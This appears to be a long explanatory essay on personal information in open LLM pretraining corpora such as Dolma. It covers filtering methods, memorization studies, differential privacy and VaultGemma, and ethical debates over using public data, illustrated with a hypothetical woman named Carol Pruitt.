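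Suppose the hospital's discharge letter for Pruitt had ended up on a university website by mistake. Dolma's original patterns would mask the ward's phone number and keep the rest. The new filter would probably remove the letter, because the first page links her name to a diagnosis and a discharge letter is not a public type of document. The newspaper's story about the fire, saved as a PDF, would probably stay, with her name and operation in it, because a news story is meant for the public, regardless of what Pruitt would have wanted.

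The filter classifies the whole document based on its opening. A council report that begins with a title page and has a resident's medical letter attached on page 40 would look harmless in both passes. The 4.9% also doesn't measure recall, which depends on how many private documents remain among the 148 million.

### Dolma 3's web pages

Web pages make up 76% of the Dolma 3 training mix, and the PDF filter does not apply to them. In the main account, Ettinger and colleagues list the steps Ai2 used to clean them. Ai2 blocked spam and adult sites, dropped pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or not in English, and removed duplicates. It then sorted the pages by topic and quality. None of these steps masks email addresses or phone numbers, or removes pages because they contain personal information.

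If that list is complete, the newer corpus has weaker privacy protections for web pages than the older one, and it would include Dana's post with her email address. Ai2 discards pages with too few letters, which probably removes some pages full of phone numbers but would not remove an ordinary post with one number at the end.

Cost may partly explain the difference. At the price of text conversion, a model could read one page from each of the 156 million PDFs for about $30,000, while reading the 9.7 billion web documents would cost about $1.8 million. But cost can't explain why the web documents weren't screened with regular expressions, which Ai2 had already run on the first Dolma. This is the larger gap because web pages make up so much of the mix.

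### Other corpora, and who is supposed to do the filtering

*Common Corpus* (2025) describes a multilingual collection that includes historical newspapers and books. Its curators did use Presidio, and they replace what it finds with invented but realistic values. They argue that placeholders change the text's form so much that a model may later have trouble with real addresses and numbers. Ai2's comparison of masking and removal did not test this claim.

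*SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a corpus of 819,322 Somali documents, of which about 65,000 (7.9%) contain strings that look like email addresses. The makers report this figure but leave removing the strings to those who build products for the public.

| Corpus | What the filter looks for | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma, web pages | Email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses | A placeholder replaces it, or the page goes if there are six or more |
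| Dolma 3, PDFs | Sensitive details in documents not meant for the public | The document goes |
| The Stack, code, as Ai2 received it | Nothing | It stays |
| *Common Corpus* | PII that Presidio detects | An invented value replaces it |
| *SomaliWeb v1* | Nothing | It stays |

The entry for the Stack relies on Soldaini and colleagues, who describe the version they used as deduplicated "but otherwise unfiltered". Ai2 then applied its own filtering to the code and to C4, but used the scientific papers as they were.

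Model developers who download these corpora often assume that someone else has already handled the personal information in them. The Korean company SKT reports in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) that it masks email addresses and phone numbers in the text it collected itself, but does not reprocess public datasets because their publishers "already apply their own PII handling". *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another language model, similarly relies on the creators of its datasets.

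This assumption is risky when the original filter covers only contact details, and wrong when a curator has left the filtering to users. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) is about medical language models trained on public web collections, including FineWeb-2 and FinePDFs. It warns that these collections may contain PII and health information, notes that all of it is already public, and adds no protection to the raw text. It too advises later users to anonymise where necessary. A diagnosis can therefore pass from a website into the finished model while everyone involved expects someone else to remove it.

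### Why names stay in

Builders leave names in partly because names are hard to detect automatically. Nearly half of Presidio's name matches in C4 were wrong, so masking all of them would have blanked out about 690 million pieces of text that were not names. A more accurate detector would make fewer of these mistakes, but it would still have to distinguish a patient called Parkinson from Parkinson's disease.

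The stronger reason is that much of what people want a model to know is about named people. Without names, a model could not learn who led which country from a history of the Second World War, or which minister resigned from a news archive. Scientific papers would lose their authors' names, and their references would be useless. In the story about the fire, masking would hide both Pruitt and the mayor, who is accountable for the town's fire service.

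This is a good argument against removing every name, but a much weaker one for leaving every page untouched, because a curator could drop only the pages that link a named person to something sensitive. Such pages made up between 0.05% and 0.3% of the Japanese web pages that Minamoto and colleagues searched. Even their least accurate method, which was wrong about nine times in ten, flagged just 2.8% of pages. Dolma's filter for toxic content removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, so curators already give up more text for other reasons than a filter of this kind would remove.

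A filter that removed every page linking a named person to a crime or illness would remove court reports, obituaries and biographies. It would also remove patients' accounts of their own treatment, which they often write because they want others to read them. A model trained on the remaining pages would learn less about justice and medicine, and some people who had chosen to speak would be excluded. To avoid this, the filter would have to take into account whether the person is a public figure and who published the information, which is much harder than detecting a name next to a diagnosis.

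Builders can also change the names and keep the story. *Where Does the Signal Live?* uses a language model to rewrite web pages for training, with instructions to preserve medical content and replace other personal details with varied fictional ones. Applied to Dana's post, this would do the reverse of what Dolma's filter does. It would keep the heart failure but attribute it to someone with another name and address. That works well for medical training, since the model needs to learn about the disease and not about Pruitt. For news or history, it would fill the corpus with false statements, and an invented name may belong to a real person.

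Changing the name does not always hide the person either. If the rewritten post still mentioned a 58-year-old school bus driver whose kitchen burned down on Alder Street, people in the town would know who she was.

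## Does a trained model retain the personal information it read?

The filters leave Carol Pruitt's name, street and operation in the corpus, but a model doesn't store a full copy of its corpus. Ai2's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The text it trained on is more than a thousand times larger, so the model cannot retain most of the wording.

Information is in a corpus if someone can find it by searching the text. A model has retained, or memorized, the information if some input leads the model to reproduce it because of its training data. Disclosure happens when a user receives the information from the model.

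Dolma may contain a mention of Pruitt's operation that leaves no usable trace in the model. A model may also retain a phone number that no user ever comes across, or that the company running the model blocks. And a model can produce a correct email address that it never read by guessing from a common pattern, such as starting Dana Pruitt's work address with "dana.pruitt". Only someone with access to the training data can tell a retained address from a guessed one, so most of the experiments below use models with open corpora.

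### Why repetition matters

Each time a passage comes up in training, it shifts the parameters only slightly, and later passages can undo the effect. A fact on a single page gets one small update, while training repeatedly reinforces a fact that appears on thousands of pages. This is one reason models readily answer questions about famous people.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, measured the effect by planting biographies of invented people in real training data. They wrote the biographies from a template, each with nine details such as a birth date, a university, an email address and an occupation. They randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in web text from DCLM. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Because the people are invented and the number of copies was random, a model's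 accuracy on the biographies left out of its training data shows how often it guesses correctly.

Recall rose with the number of copies of a biography in the training data. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies were enough for nearly 100% accuracy, but only when the tester supplied most of the other details in the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the tester supplied only the name. The models also retained some types of detail better than others, so a model may reproduce a person's occupation but not the email address from the same page.

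With the same number of copies, the model trained on 500 billion tokens also generally retained less than the one trained on 100 billion. If retention depended only on copies per token, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to about 950 copies in Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion training tokens. Two corpus sizes are too few to establish such a rule, and larger models need fewer copies. Still, the result suggests that a model of Olmo 3's size is unlikely to retain a local news story reposted two or three times.

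However, Wei and colleagues also planted questions from standard benchmarks, and for some of these a single copy was enough to improve the models' answers. The finished model had not memorized planted text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it retained more when the text appeared only in the last quarter than when the same copies were spread over the whole run.

They therefore recommend placing sensitive text early in training. But a curator would first have to find that text, which Dolma's filters mostly fail to do, and could then leave it out instead.

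A model can retain personal details even when the wording varies across its training text. In another experiment, the researchers planted differently worded versions of each biography instead of identical copies, and the models still reproduced the details. At high numbers of copies, the larger model reproduced more details when prompted with only the name than the model that had seen identical text. Five newspapers that each rewrite the story of Pruitt's fire might therefore make her operation easier to retrieve than five exact reposts would.

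The models could also sometimes link a pseudonym to a person's description. Wei and colleagues planted chat logs under random usernames, then asked the models which of ten usernames belonged to someone with certain interests and habits. The best accuracy was 34%, on chats that appeared 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. Dolma's Reddit posts pose the same kind of risk, but few of them are likely to appear 64 times.

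### Tests on real email addresses and phone numbers

Experiments that plant biographies in training data show what affects retention, but they can't measure how much real personal information ordinary models retain, because the researchers chose how often each biography appeared.

An early study, *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022), tested whether GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the Pile, could reproduce 3,238 email addresses from the Enron collection of company emails, which is part of the Pile. Given the text around each address, the largest model reproduced up to 8.8% of the addresses. The best result was 1.45% when the prompt included the owner's name but not the part after the @ sign. The addresses that the model reproduced from surrounding text appeared a median of about 30 times in the collection, compared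 with 6 for all the addresses tested.

More recent tests give different estimates of how common retention is. In the 2026 paper that recounted the Pile, Subramani and colleagues tested Pythia, another family of models trained on it, with 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses that they had confirmed by hand. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%.

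In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 languages and found far lower rates in multilingual models trained on mC4, an open corpus of web pages.

| Test | Largest model | Email addresses reproduced | Phone numbers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 8.8% of 3,238 | Not tested |
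| Subramani and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion | 19.6% of 214 | 4.2% of 142 |
| Luo and colleagues | mGPT, 13 billion | 1.1% of about 49,000 | 0.2% of about 51,000 |

Repetition may explain part of the gap. The Pile includes code, mailing lists and company emails, in which the same address can recur many times. Subramani and colleagues do not report how often their items appeared, so nobody can check this from their results. They also drew equal samples from five kinds of source, so 13.6% is not an estimate for the Pile as a whole. Their figure for phone numbers is based on only six successes.

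Guessing may also explain some of the correct answers. Luo and colleagues measured how much of each email address or phone number already appeared in the prompt. The overlap averaged 90% for addresses that the 13-billion-parameter model got right and 50% for those it got wrong. Many of the correct phone numbers differed by only a digit or two from a fax number or extension in the prompt. When the researchers counted only items with little overlap, the success rate fell almost to zero. The model could also complete addresses that were not in its training data if the prompt contained strong enough hints.

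This is good evidence that earlier studies counted some guesses as memories, but it doesn't show that models retain almost nothing. A model may well have memorized an address that is also easy to guess, and the stricter count leaves such cases out. Wei and colleagues' planted biographies avoid this problem and show that models do retain a text once it appears often enough.

It makes little difference to Dana whether a stranger got her address from the model's memory or from a good guess. But it affects the remedy, because removing her blog post from the corpus would not prevent the guess.

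All these tests favour the model, because the tester starts with the original document. Huang and colleagues argue that anyone who has the text around an address in a public corpus can read the address there. The argument is weaker if the page has since disappeared from the web, or if a user receives the address by accident. Luo and colleagues tested for accidental disclosure by having their models produce lists of contact details for no particular person. Fewer than 1% of the results matched real entries in the corpus, and many of the addresses were generic, such as those beginning with "info@".

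Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on Ai2's OLMo models. Subramani and colleagues chose Pythia over OLMo partly because they wanted to test types of information that Dolma's builders had already masked. Pruitt's name, street and diagnosis would remain after masking, and none of these three studies tested details of that kind.

### How one person's data affects another's

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that removing one person's data, such as Dana's address, can affect other people too. They fine-tuned existing models, meaning they trained them further on a small collection of text. In their main experiments, this text was a set of encyclopedia articles with Enron email addresses inserted, each address appearing in only one place.

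In one experiment, researchers removed from the fine-tuning data every address that the model had output, then repeated the fine-tuning. The new model output addresses that the first one had not. The researchers removed those too, and more appeared. The same test inputs stopped producing further addresses only after four rounds. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Retraining on unchanged data produced fewer new addresses than retraining after a removal, so chance differences between training runs don't fully explain the result.

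The original model had given the newly exposed addresses a high probability, so it was already close to outputting them.

Adding data had a larger effect. A model fine-tuned on half the addresses gave out 57 of them, while one fine-tuned on all of them gave out 283. Some of the additional addresses had also been in the smaller set. In the most extreme case, the number of addresses given out from the same small group rose about 7.5-fold as the researchers added other people's addresses.

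Borkar and colleagues also found 177 addresses that the model had already trained on but output only after further training on other text. When they removed later passages that contained matching names and repeated that part of the training, only 10 of the 177 still appeared. Placing sensitive text early in training is therefore a less reliable protection than the planted biographies suggest, since later text about someone with a similar name can lead the model to output it.

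These results come from fine-tuning on a small collection, where a single address makes up a much larger share of the text than it would in Dolma, so the effect in pretraining could be much weaker. Borkar and colleagues also counted every address that appeared in both the training data and the model's output, so some of the 283 may be guesses from common name patterns. Training on more addresses would make a model better at such guesses.

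Deleting a page from the corpus does not change a model that has already trained on it. To fulfill a person's request to remove their data, the developer would have to retrain the model or try to edit it, and Borkar and colleagues show that even retraining can expose someone else's personal information.

### Why blocking exact copies is not enough

A company that runs a model can compare each answer with the training data and block any long passage that matches. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, built a filter that blocked every exact copy above a set length, but the models still produced near copies with different punctuation, spelling or synonyms. In the worst case the researchers examined, counting near copies as well as exact ones doubled the measured amount of memorization.

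Such filters suit copyright better than privacy. "Carol Pruitt had heart surgery" reveals her operation as fully as the newspaper's own sentence does. The filter in GitHub's Copilot, a program that suggests computer code, looked for matches of about 150 characters, which is much longer than a name with a street address or a diagnosis. A filter that blocked matches of three or four words would catch more personal details, but it would also block many ordinary phrases.

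### Deduplication

Huang and colleagues recommend deduplication, which means removing repeated text before training, as a direct response to the evidence on repetition. Curators do it anyway, because a model learns more from two different pages than from the same page twice.

Removing near copies mainly requires a pass over the whole corpus to compare documents, which takes much less compute than training. It can also discard useful text, such as a correction that appears in only one of two similar news stories.

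Deduplication reduces the risk of memorization but doesn't set an upper limit on it. As Ippolito and colleagues point out, a model can still memorize a text that appears only once. Deduplication also leaves the five rewritten versions of the fire story in place. Ai2 partly reverses the effect of deduplication by repeating the best-rated web pages in Dolma 3, although seven copies are still few in a corpus of nearly 6 trillion tokens.

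### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the result of a computation. Suppose D is a training corpus and D′ is the same corpus without one record. For any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value is stricter. The number δ (delta) allows for a very small chance that the limit fails.

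To achieve this in a language model, developers change each step of training:

1. For every record in a batch, the program calculates how that record alone would change the parameters.
2. If the change is larger than a fixed size, the program shrinks it to that size.
3. The program adds up the changes and then adds random noise, so that the total reveals little about whether any one record was there.
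4. It updates the parameters with the noisy total.

A fact that many records share still affects the model because their contributions add up and stand out from the noise, while a fact in only one record mostly disappears.

The newest model pretrained this way appears to be VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in 9 billion. Since e² is about 7.4, including a record in the training data can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times more likely. If someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain passage about Pruitt was in the training data, studying the model could raise that to at most about 7%.

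Researchers tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training text and detected no memorization, either exact or approximate. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorized a detectable amount, though newer ones had memorized less.

The protection makes training less stable and requires much larger batches and more computation, according to Google Research's announcement, *VaultGemma*. Google trained the model with 100,000 updates, each using about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That is about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or nine times as many as Ai2 used for an Olmo 3 model with seven times the parameters.

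The resulting model is also weaker. The first three rows of the table come from Sinha and colleagues. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), in which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim against Wikipedia.

| Test (percentage correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, similar size | GPT-2, from 2019 |
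|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Quiz questions about facts | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Claims in articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Gemma 3 is also a newer design, which could account for some of the gap. But Gemma 2, an ordinary model with twice as many parameters as VaultGemma and the same mixture of training data, scored 49.4 and 50.3 on the two sets of articles.

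The loss of factual knowledge is hard to avoid, because the noise that hides Pruitt's operation also hides equally rare harmless facts. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model, for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With enough noise to bring ε to 13 or lower, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass.

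When the private models had failed to learn a fact, they tended to state something false rather than leave it out. For example, a model asked about Pruitt's health might attribute an illness to her that she never had. That would protect her actual diagnosis but could still harm her.

### A limit per document does not protect a person

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words. Pruitt could appear in many such sequences, drawn from the newspaper story, its reposts, Dana's blog post, and perhaps a church newsletter and a fundraising page.

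The limit weakens quickly as sequences add up. If k sequences mention her operation, the largest possible factor rises from e^ε to about e^(kε):

| Sequences that mention her | Largest factor with ε = 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 55 |
| 5 | 22,000 |
| 7 | 1.2 million |

At five or more, the guarantee puts almost no limit on what someone could learn from the model. Exact copies also count separately. Sinha and colleagues report that their training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources.

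The table gives the worst case the mathematics allows. The experiment with invented facts shows that the noise still makes facts with few copies hard to learn, so Pruitt's actual protection is probably much better than the guarantee.

In principle, a developer could treat everything about one person as a single record. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) explains that this is very difficult for ordinary text because differential privacy assumes records with clear borders, and people constantly write about each other. In one of the paper's examples, Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob then discusses it with Charlie. If a developer removed every message Alice wrote, Bob's messages would still mention her divorce.

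A page can also contain information about several people. Dana's blog post is about her aunt but includes Dana's email address, so it would have to count towards both their records. To group the pages correctly, the developer would need to work out that "my aunt", "Carol Pruitt" and "the bus driver on Alder Street" are the same woman, which would mean compiling a file on her and on everyone else in the corpus.

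## Is information that people made public free to use without asking them again?

Filters leave most of the story about Carol Pruitt's fire in the corpus, and curators cannot promise that no model will retain it. It therefore matters whether Ai2 was entitled to use the story. Laws differ on this, but it is also an ethical question, and people disagree about how much it matters that the page was already public. Some think that is enough to justify the use. Others would allow it if the curator takes precautions that match the risk. A third group argues that permission for everyone to read a page is not permission to use it for any purpose.

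### The case for free use

In the data sheet for the first version of Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues note that they took the text from public sites, where it "is or has been accessible" to anyone with a browser. On this view, anyone who may read a page may also learn from it, just as a historian may use a newspaper archive without asking permission from everyone who appears in it, and it makes no moral difference whether the reader is a person or a machine.

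Soldaini and colleagues add that Ai2 created the dataset "in aggregate", without separately identifying any individual's content. A defender could go further and argue that a model gains almost nothing from any single page, since it learns how people write about heart surgery from many pages and would have learned the same without Pruitt's. The experiments on memorization partly support this, because models rarely retain details that appear only a few times in a large corpus.

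This argument is stronger for training than for publishing. Dolma contains individual pages with their web addresses, rather than aggregates like those in a census table, so anyone who downloads it can read about Pruitt's operation even if no model has memorized it. The curator of an open corpus therefore republishes the story, unlike a company that trains on a private copy.

Asking everyone is also impossible in practice. Dolma has 3.7 billion web documents, and its builders cannot tell who wrote many of them. Many people post anonymously on purpose, and Soldaini and colleagues consider it ethically fraught to infer who they are. A curator would have to identify whoever wrote an anonymous post about depression before asking for her consent. People who are only mentioned in a text would be even harder to find.

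However, a curator's inability to get everyone's consent does not by itself make it acceptable to use the text without it, since the curator could use less text instead. Defenders of free use therefore need to show that the benefits are large enough. For open corpora, they can point to outside scrutiny, such as the audit of CommonPool. If curators stopped publishing their corpora, companies would probably keep training on similar text that outsiders could not inspect. This is a good reason to give auditors access, but a weaker reason to let everyone else keep a copy.

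### Safeguards in proportion to the risk

The Dolma team accepts that a corpus can harm people, so it does not rely on public availability alone when deciding how to use data. The team consulted legal and ethics experts early in the project. It followed accepted practices where these existed, such as masking contact details, and decided other questions case by case. It believes in giving up some model performance or reproducibility when a use of the data could seriously harm individuals.

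An advantage of this approach is that it distinguishes a bread recipe from a medical diagnosis. Much of the web reveals nothing sensitive about anyone, so if consent were required for every page, most of the work of obtaining it would go to pages that put nobody at risk.

The builders also considered arrangements that would allow explicit consent, such as data trusts, in which an organisation manages data on behalf of the people it comes from. They decided against these for the time being because they wanted Dolma to resemble the data behind leading models, none of which was trained on such data. They also considered that others were already pretraining on the same sources. One more corpus may add little harm if companies already train on the story of Pruitt's fire, but every curator can make that argument by pointing to the others. An open corpus also makes the story available to people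 who would never have processed Common Crawl's raw files themselves.

Safeguards justify the use only if they match the risks, and Dolma's match them poorly. Its filter masks the neighbour's phone number but leaves Pruitt's operation in the text. In the 2023 data sheet, Soldaini and colleagues also counted the licence as a protection, because it restricted access and prohibited some discriminatory uses. The current licence has no such restrictions.

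Ai2 also offers a form for people who want their information removed, but offering removal is not the same as getting consent. Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, makes this point about a 2019 exhibition in Milan that displayed collections of face photographs. One collection, which Lyons had helped to create, showed Japanese women who had agreed to research use. The organisers hadn't asked the women for permission to exhibit the photographs, but said that anyone who recognised her own face could have it taken down. Lyons replies that consent has to come beforehand to mean anything. By the time he noticed the problem, visitors and journalists had spread photographs of the display online, much as copies of a corpus spread. A picture agency was selling one that showed a woman who now had a public career. Lyons needed several days to get that photograph removed and could not undo the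 rest.

*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more demanding test. Three of its six authors work at Ai2, and one of them, Jesse Dodge, also helped build Dolma. The playbook advises developers not to assume that public data is appropriate just because the law allows them to scrape it. Developers should ask whether the people in the data know that it is on the website and whether they agreed to let third parties collect it. If the agreement was part of the terms of service, developers should also ask whether users were aware of it. For the story of Pruitt's fire, the first answer is uncertain, since she was in hospital when it appeared, and the second is no. But the playbook leaves the decision to the developer, who can still use the story after considering these questions.

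### Contextual integrity

Critics of the argument from public availability often rely on contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. A doctor may share a patient's symptoms with a specialist but not with the patient's employer, so the symptoms are neither simply public nor simply private.

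Brown and colleagues list five features that describe a flow of information: the data subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information is shared, such as "in confidence". If any of the five changes, people's expectations of privacy may change too.

Suppose that Pruitt joins an online forum for heart patients after the fire. Under a username, she writes that she has had dizzy spells since her operation, that she hasn't told the school district, and that her brother has the same heart condition. Anyone can read the forum without a password, because new patients often find it through a search engine. The theory can be applied to her post in four steps:

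1. Identify the setting and its purpose. Here, patients share experiences to help each other.
2. Describe the original flow by its five features.
3. Describe the new flow in the same way and look for changes.
4. Ask whether the norms of the setting allow these changes and, if they don't, whether the new use has a strong enough justification.

The table shows the second and third steps.

| Feature | In the forum | In an open pretraining corpus |
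|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Pruitt and her brother | The same |
| Sender | Pruitt | Common Crawl, then the curator |
| Recipient | Patients, their families and passing readers | Anyone who downloads the corpus, and perhaps users of a model trained on it |
| Type of information | Symptoms and family history | The same |
| Transmission principle | Readers may learn from it and reply | Anyone may copy it and use it for any purpose the licence allows |

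The sender, the recipient and the transmission principle have all changed. Whether the forum's norms allow this depends on the use. A search engine that leads another heart patient to the post serves the forum's purpose, but someone from the school district who searches a downloaded corpus for bus drivers with health problems plainly violates the forum's norms.

Training a model is harder to judge. A model might help other patients if it learns from thousands of such posts that dizziness is common after heart surgery, but repeating Pruitt's story to her employer would betray her trust. Contextual integrity doesn't rule out training altogether, but it gives a reason to treat forum posts differently from encyclopedia articles, even though both are public.

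The theory is hard to apply to a whole corpus. Members of the forum may disagree about its norms, and no curator can study the setting of each of 3.7 billion documents. A curator could at least sort websites into broad types, such as patient forums, news sites and shops, and set a rule for each type.

Norms also change. If scraping becomes common enough, people will come to expect it, and it would then pass a test based only on expectations. Nissenbaum tries to avoid this problem by also asking whether a new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting. If patients stopped mentioning their symptoms on a forum because they expected companies to scrape their posts, the forum would help them less, however well they understood the practice.

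### The Harvard Facebook dataset

Researchers were arguing about the use of public data well before large language models. In 2006, sociologists from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles began downloading the Facebook profiles of an entire class of 1,640 college students. They had permission from Facebook and the college but did not ask the students. They planned to repeat the collection every year until the class graduated. They also obtained the students' housing records. In September 2008 they released the first part of the data to other researchers, without the students' names or the name of the college.

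Zimmer (2010), in *But the data is already public*, describes how he identified the college as Harvard within days, using only the public guide to the data and the team's own remarks. The guide listed subjects of study that only Harvard offered in that form. It also showed that just one student came from Wyoming and one was Hungarian. Someone who found such a student's name in a local newspaper could have looked up that person's political views or sexual interests in the data. Zimmer did not try to identify anyone. The team suspended access in October 2008, and the dataset was still offline in May 2010.

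Jason Kaufman, who led the project, defended it by comparing the team to someone who takes notes on passers-by in a public square and would not be expected to ask for their consent. Zimmer rejects the comparison because an observer in a square sees only the people who happen to be there, cannot watch all of them at once and learns little beyond their appearance. The researchers collected data on a known group year after year, including their friendships and beliefs. Some of the profiles may not have been public, because students could restrict them to other members of the college network, and the assistants who downloaded them belonged to that network.

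Zimmer uses four kinds of privacy violation from earlier research to assess the project. They apply only partly to Dolma.

| Possible violation | Harvard dataset | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting a large amount of personal information | Four years of profiles for one class, combined with housing records | Far more people, but no file on each person |
| Improper access | Assistants could see profiles that outsiders could not | Less likely, since large crawls mostly collect pages that need no password |
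| Use for a new purpose without permission | Profiles meant for friends became research data | Pages written for many purposes became training data |
| Errors that people cannot correct | Students did not know about the data and could not check it | Most people do not know they are in it, and a later correction to a page does not reach the copy |

Dolma most resembles the Harvard team's dataset in using people's information for a new purpose. The Harvard data was more revealing because it brought together many facts about the same person. Dolma does not do this, although anyone who has the corpus can search it for a name.

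Kaufman also asked what hackers would want to do with the students' information. Zimmer thinks this question assumes that privacy is safe as long as nobody is harmed. He contrasts this assumption with a theory based on dignity, in which taking personal information out of its setting and putting it in a database is already wrong because people lose control over their information.

This disagreement also separates Zimmer from those who would rely on safeguards. A corpus with a good enough filter would be acceptable if only harm matters, but if dignity matters too, Pruitt has a complaint even if nobody ever reads her forum post in the corpus. The dignity view explains why people object to secret collection that never hurts them. It is less clear how serious the wrong is when a program processes a post among billions of others and no person looks at it, and no experiment on models can settle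 that question.

### Scraping and the public interest

In *The Great Scrape*, the law professors Solove and Hartzog (2025) accept that scraping is useful but deny that public availability gives scrapers a "free pass". Automated collection lets scrapers gather and keep far more information than anyone could by hand. It also separates that information from the circumstances in which people shared it, such as who they were talking to and why. Xiao, in *Bad Bots*, similarly argues that people keep a privacy interest in what they post publicly because they post in an environment of "obscurity and trust". Anyone can read Pruitt's forum post, but she can reasonably assume that few people outside the forum will.

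Solove and Hartzog contrast scraping for AI with web search. A search engine also copies pages, but it sends visitors back to the website, whereas they see other scraping as benefiting only the scraper. This is less true of an open corpus, which anyone can use for research at no cost. But unlike a corpus, a search engine might bring Pruitt a reply from another patient.

They consider it practically impossible for scrapers to ask everyone for permission, and warn that a total ban on scraping would damage web search, archives, journalism and research. Instead, they want the law to require a legitimate basis for scraping, encourage it where it serves the public interest, and restrict it where it is harmful or risky.

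Dolma has a fairly strong claim to serve the public interest because it is free, well documented and open to study by outsiders. But its licence allows almost any use, including commercial use. Anyone applying a public-interest test would therefore have to consider what each user does with the corpus as well as why Ai2 published it.

Paying websites does not solve the problem either. In 2023 OpenAI made agreements with the Associated Press and with Axel Springer, the owner of Politico. As Solove and Hartzog point out, news stories contain a lot of personal data, but the people in them have no part in these agreements and are not paid. If the local newspaper sold its archive to an AI company, the newspaper would have consented to the use of the fire story, but Pruitt would not have.

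### Training only on text meant for the public

Brown and colleagues propose the stricter rule that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly produced for public use. They argue that "publicly accessible does not mean public-intended". In one of their examples, a programmer put a name, address and phone number on GitHub as contact information, and researchers later extracted these details from a language model.

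Under this rule, a developer could first train a model on text meant for the public and then adapt it to one person's private messages, for that person's use only. The developer would not have to contact billions of people, but would need to know which texts their authors meant for the public.

In Dolma, the text most clearly meant for everyone is in books, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. They contain about 80 billion tokens, or 2.6% of the corpus, which is less than the 140 billion that the 2022 rule of thumb recommends for a model with 7 billion parameters. Adding computer code would raise the share to 16%, although code sites also contain text with a narrower purpose, such as the programmer's contact details. Many web pages, such as government advice and company announcements, are also clearly meant for everyone, so the true share is probably higher. Brown and colleagues acknowledge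 that such text is hard to separate from the rest.

The rule also leaves unclear whose intention should count. The newspaper meant its story about the fire for the public, but Pruitt may not have wanted anyone to read about her operation. The rule allows the story to be used if the author's intention is enough, but it excludes much news and biography if the subject must agree too. Brown and colleagues give doxing, the publishing of someone's private details to expose them, as an example of public text that developers should not treat as free to use. This suggests that the subject's wishes matter, but they do not explain how to treat ordinary reporting.

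### Hard cases

Soldaini and colleagues describe the sensitive material in Dolma as information that web users "chose to put publicly online". That choice justifies using only part of the personal information in the corpus, because people also post about others. Pruitt's niece Dana chose to put her own email address in her blog post, but she made that choice for her aunt when she included Pruitt's diagnosis.

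A rule that always required the subject's consent would let a mayor keep a report about the town's fire service out of the corpus. Journalists publish facts about people without their consent when they judge that the public should know them. A curator could arguably rely on this judgement, but a newspaper can later correct or withdraw its story, while the copies in a corpus stay as they were.

**Deleted text.** The data sheet's argument covers text that "has been" accessible, so it includes pages since taken down. Suppose Pruitt deletes her forum post before she goes back to work. Brown and colleagues warn that a model trained on the earlier version can become an unintended archive of it. Deletion is also a much clearer sign of what she wants than any general norm of the forum. Ai2 respected deletions of Reddit posts, but its data sheet describes no similar check for web pages.

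There are good reasons to keep some deleted pages. If a politician deletes an old promise, an archive lets voters still see it. This reason does not apply to a page about a bus driver's dizzy spells, and even in the politician's case, a public archive would serve voters better than a training corpus.

Dolma's Reddit posts go back to December 2005. Someone who wrote about a divorce then could not have given informed consent to training a kind of system that did not yet exist. Defenders of free use can answer that publishing has always exposed people to uses they did not foresee. For example, someone who wrote a letter to a newspaper in 1960 did not expect it to appear in a searchable database. That may make the new use less surprising, but it doesn't mean people consented to it when they published.

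Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya note in *Privacy in Public?* that when a social media company changes hands, so does control of its data, which they see as a reason to ask what it means for the data to be public. Consent is also unclear for newer posts. A patient who posts in 2026 may well know that AI companies scrape websites, but she may keep posting because she needs the forum's help.

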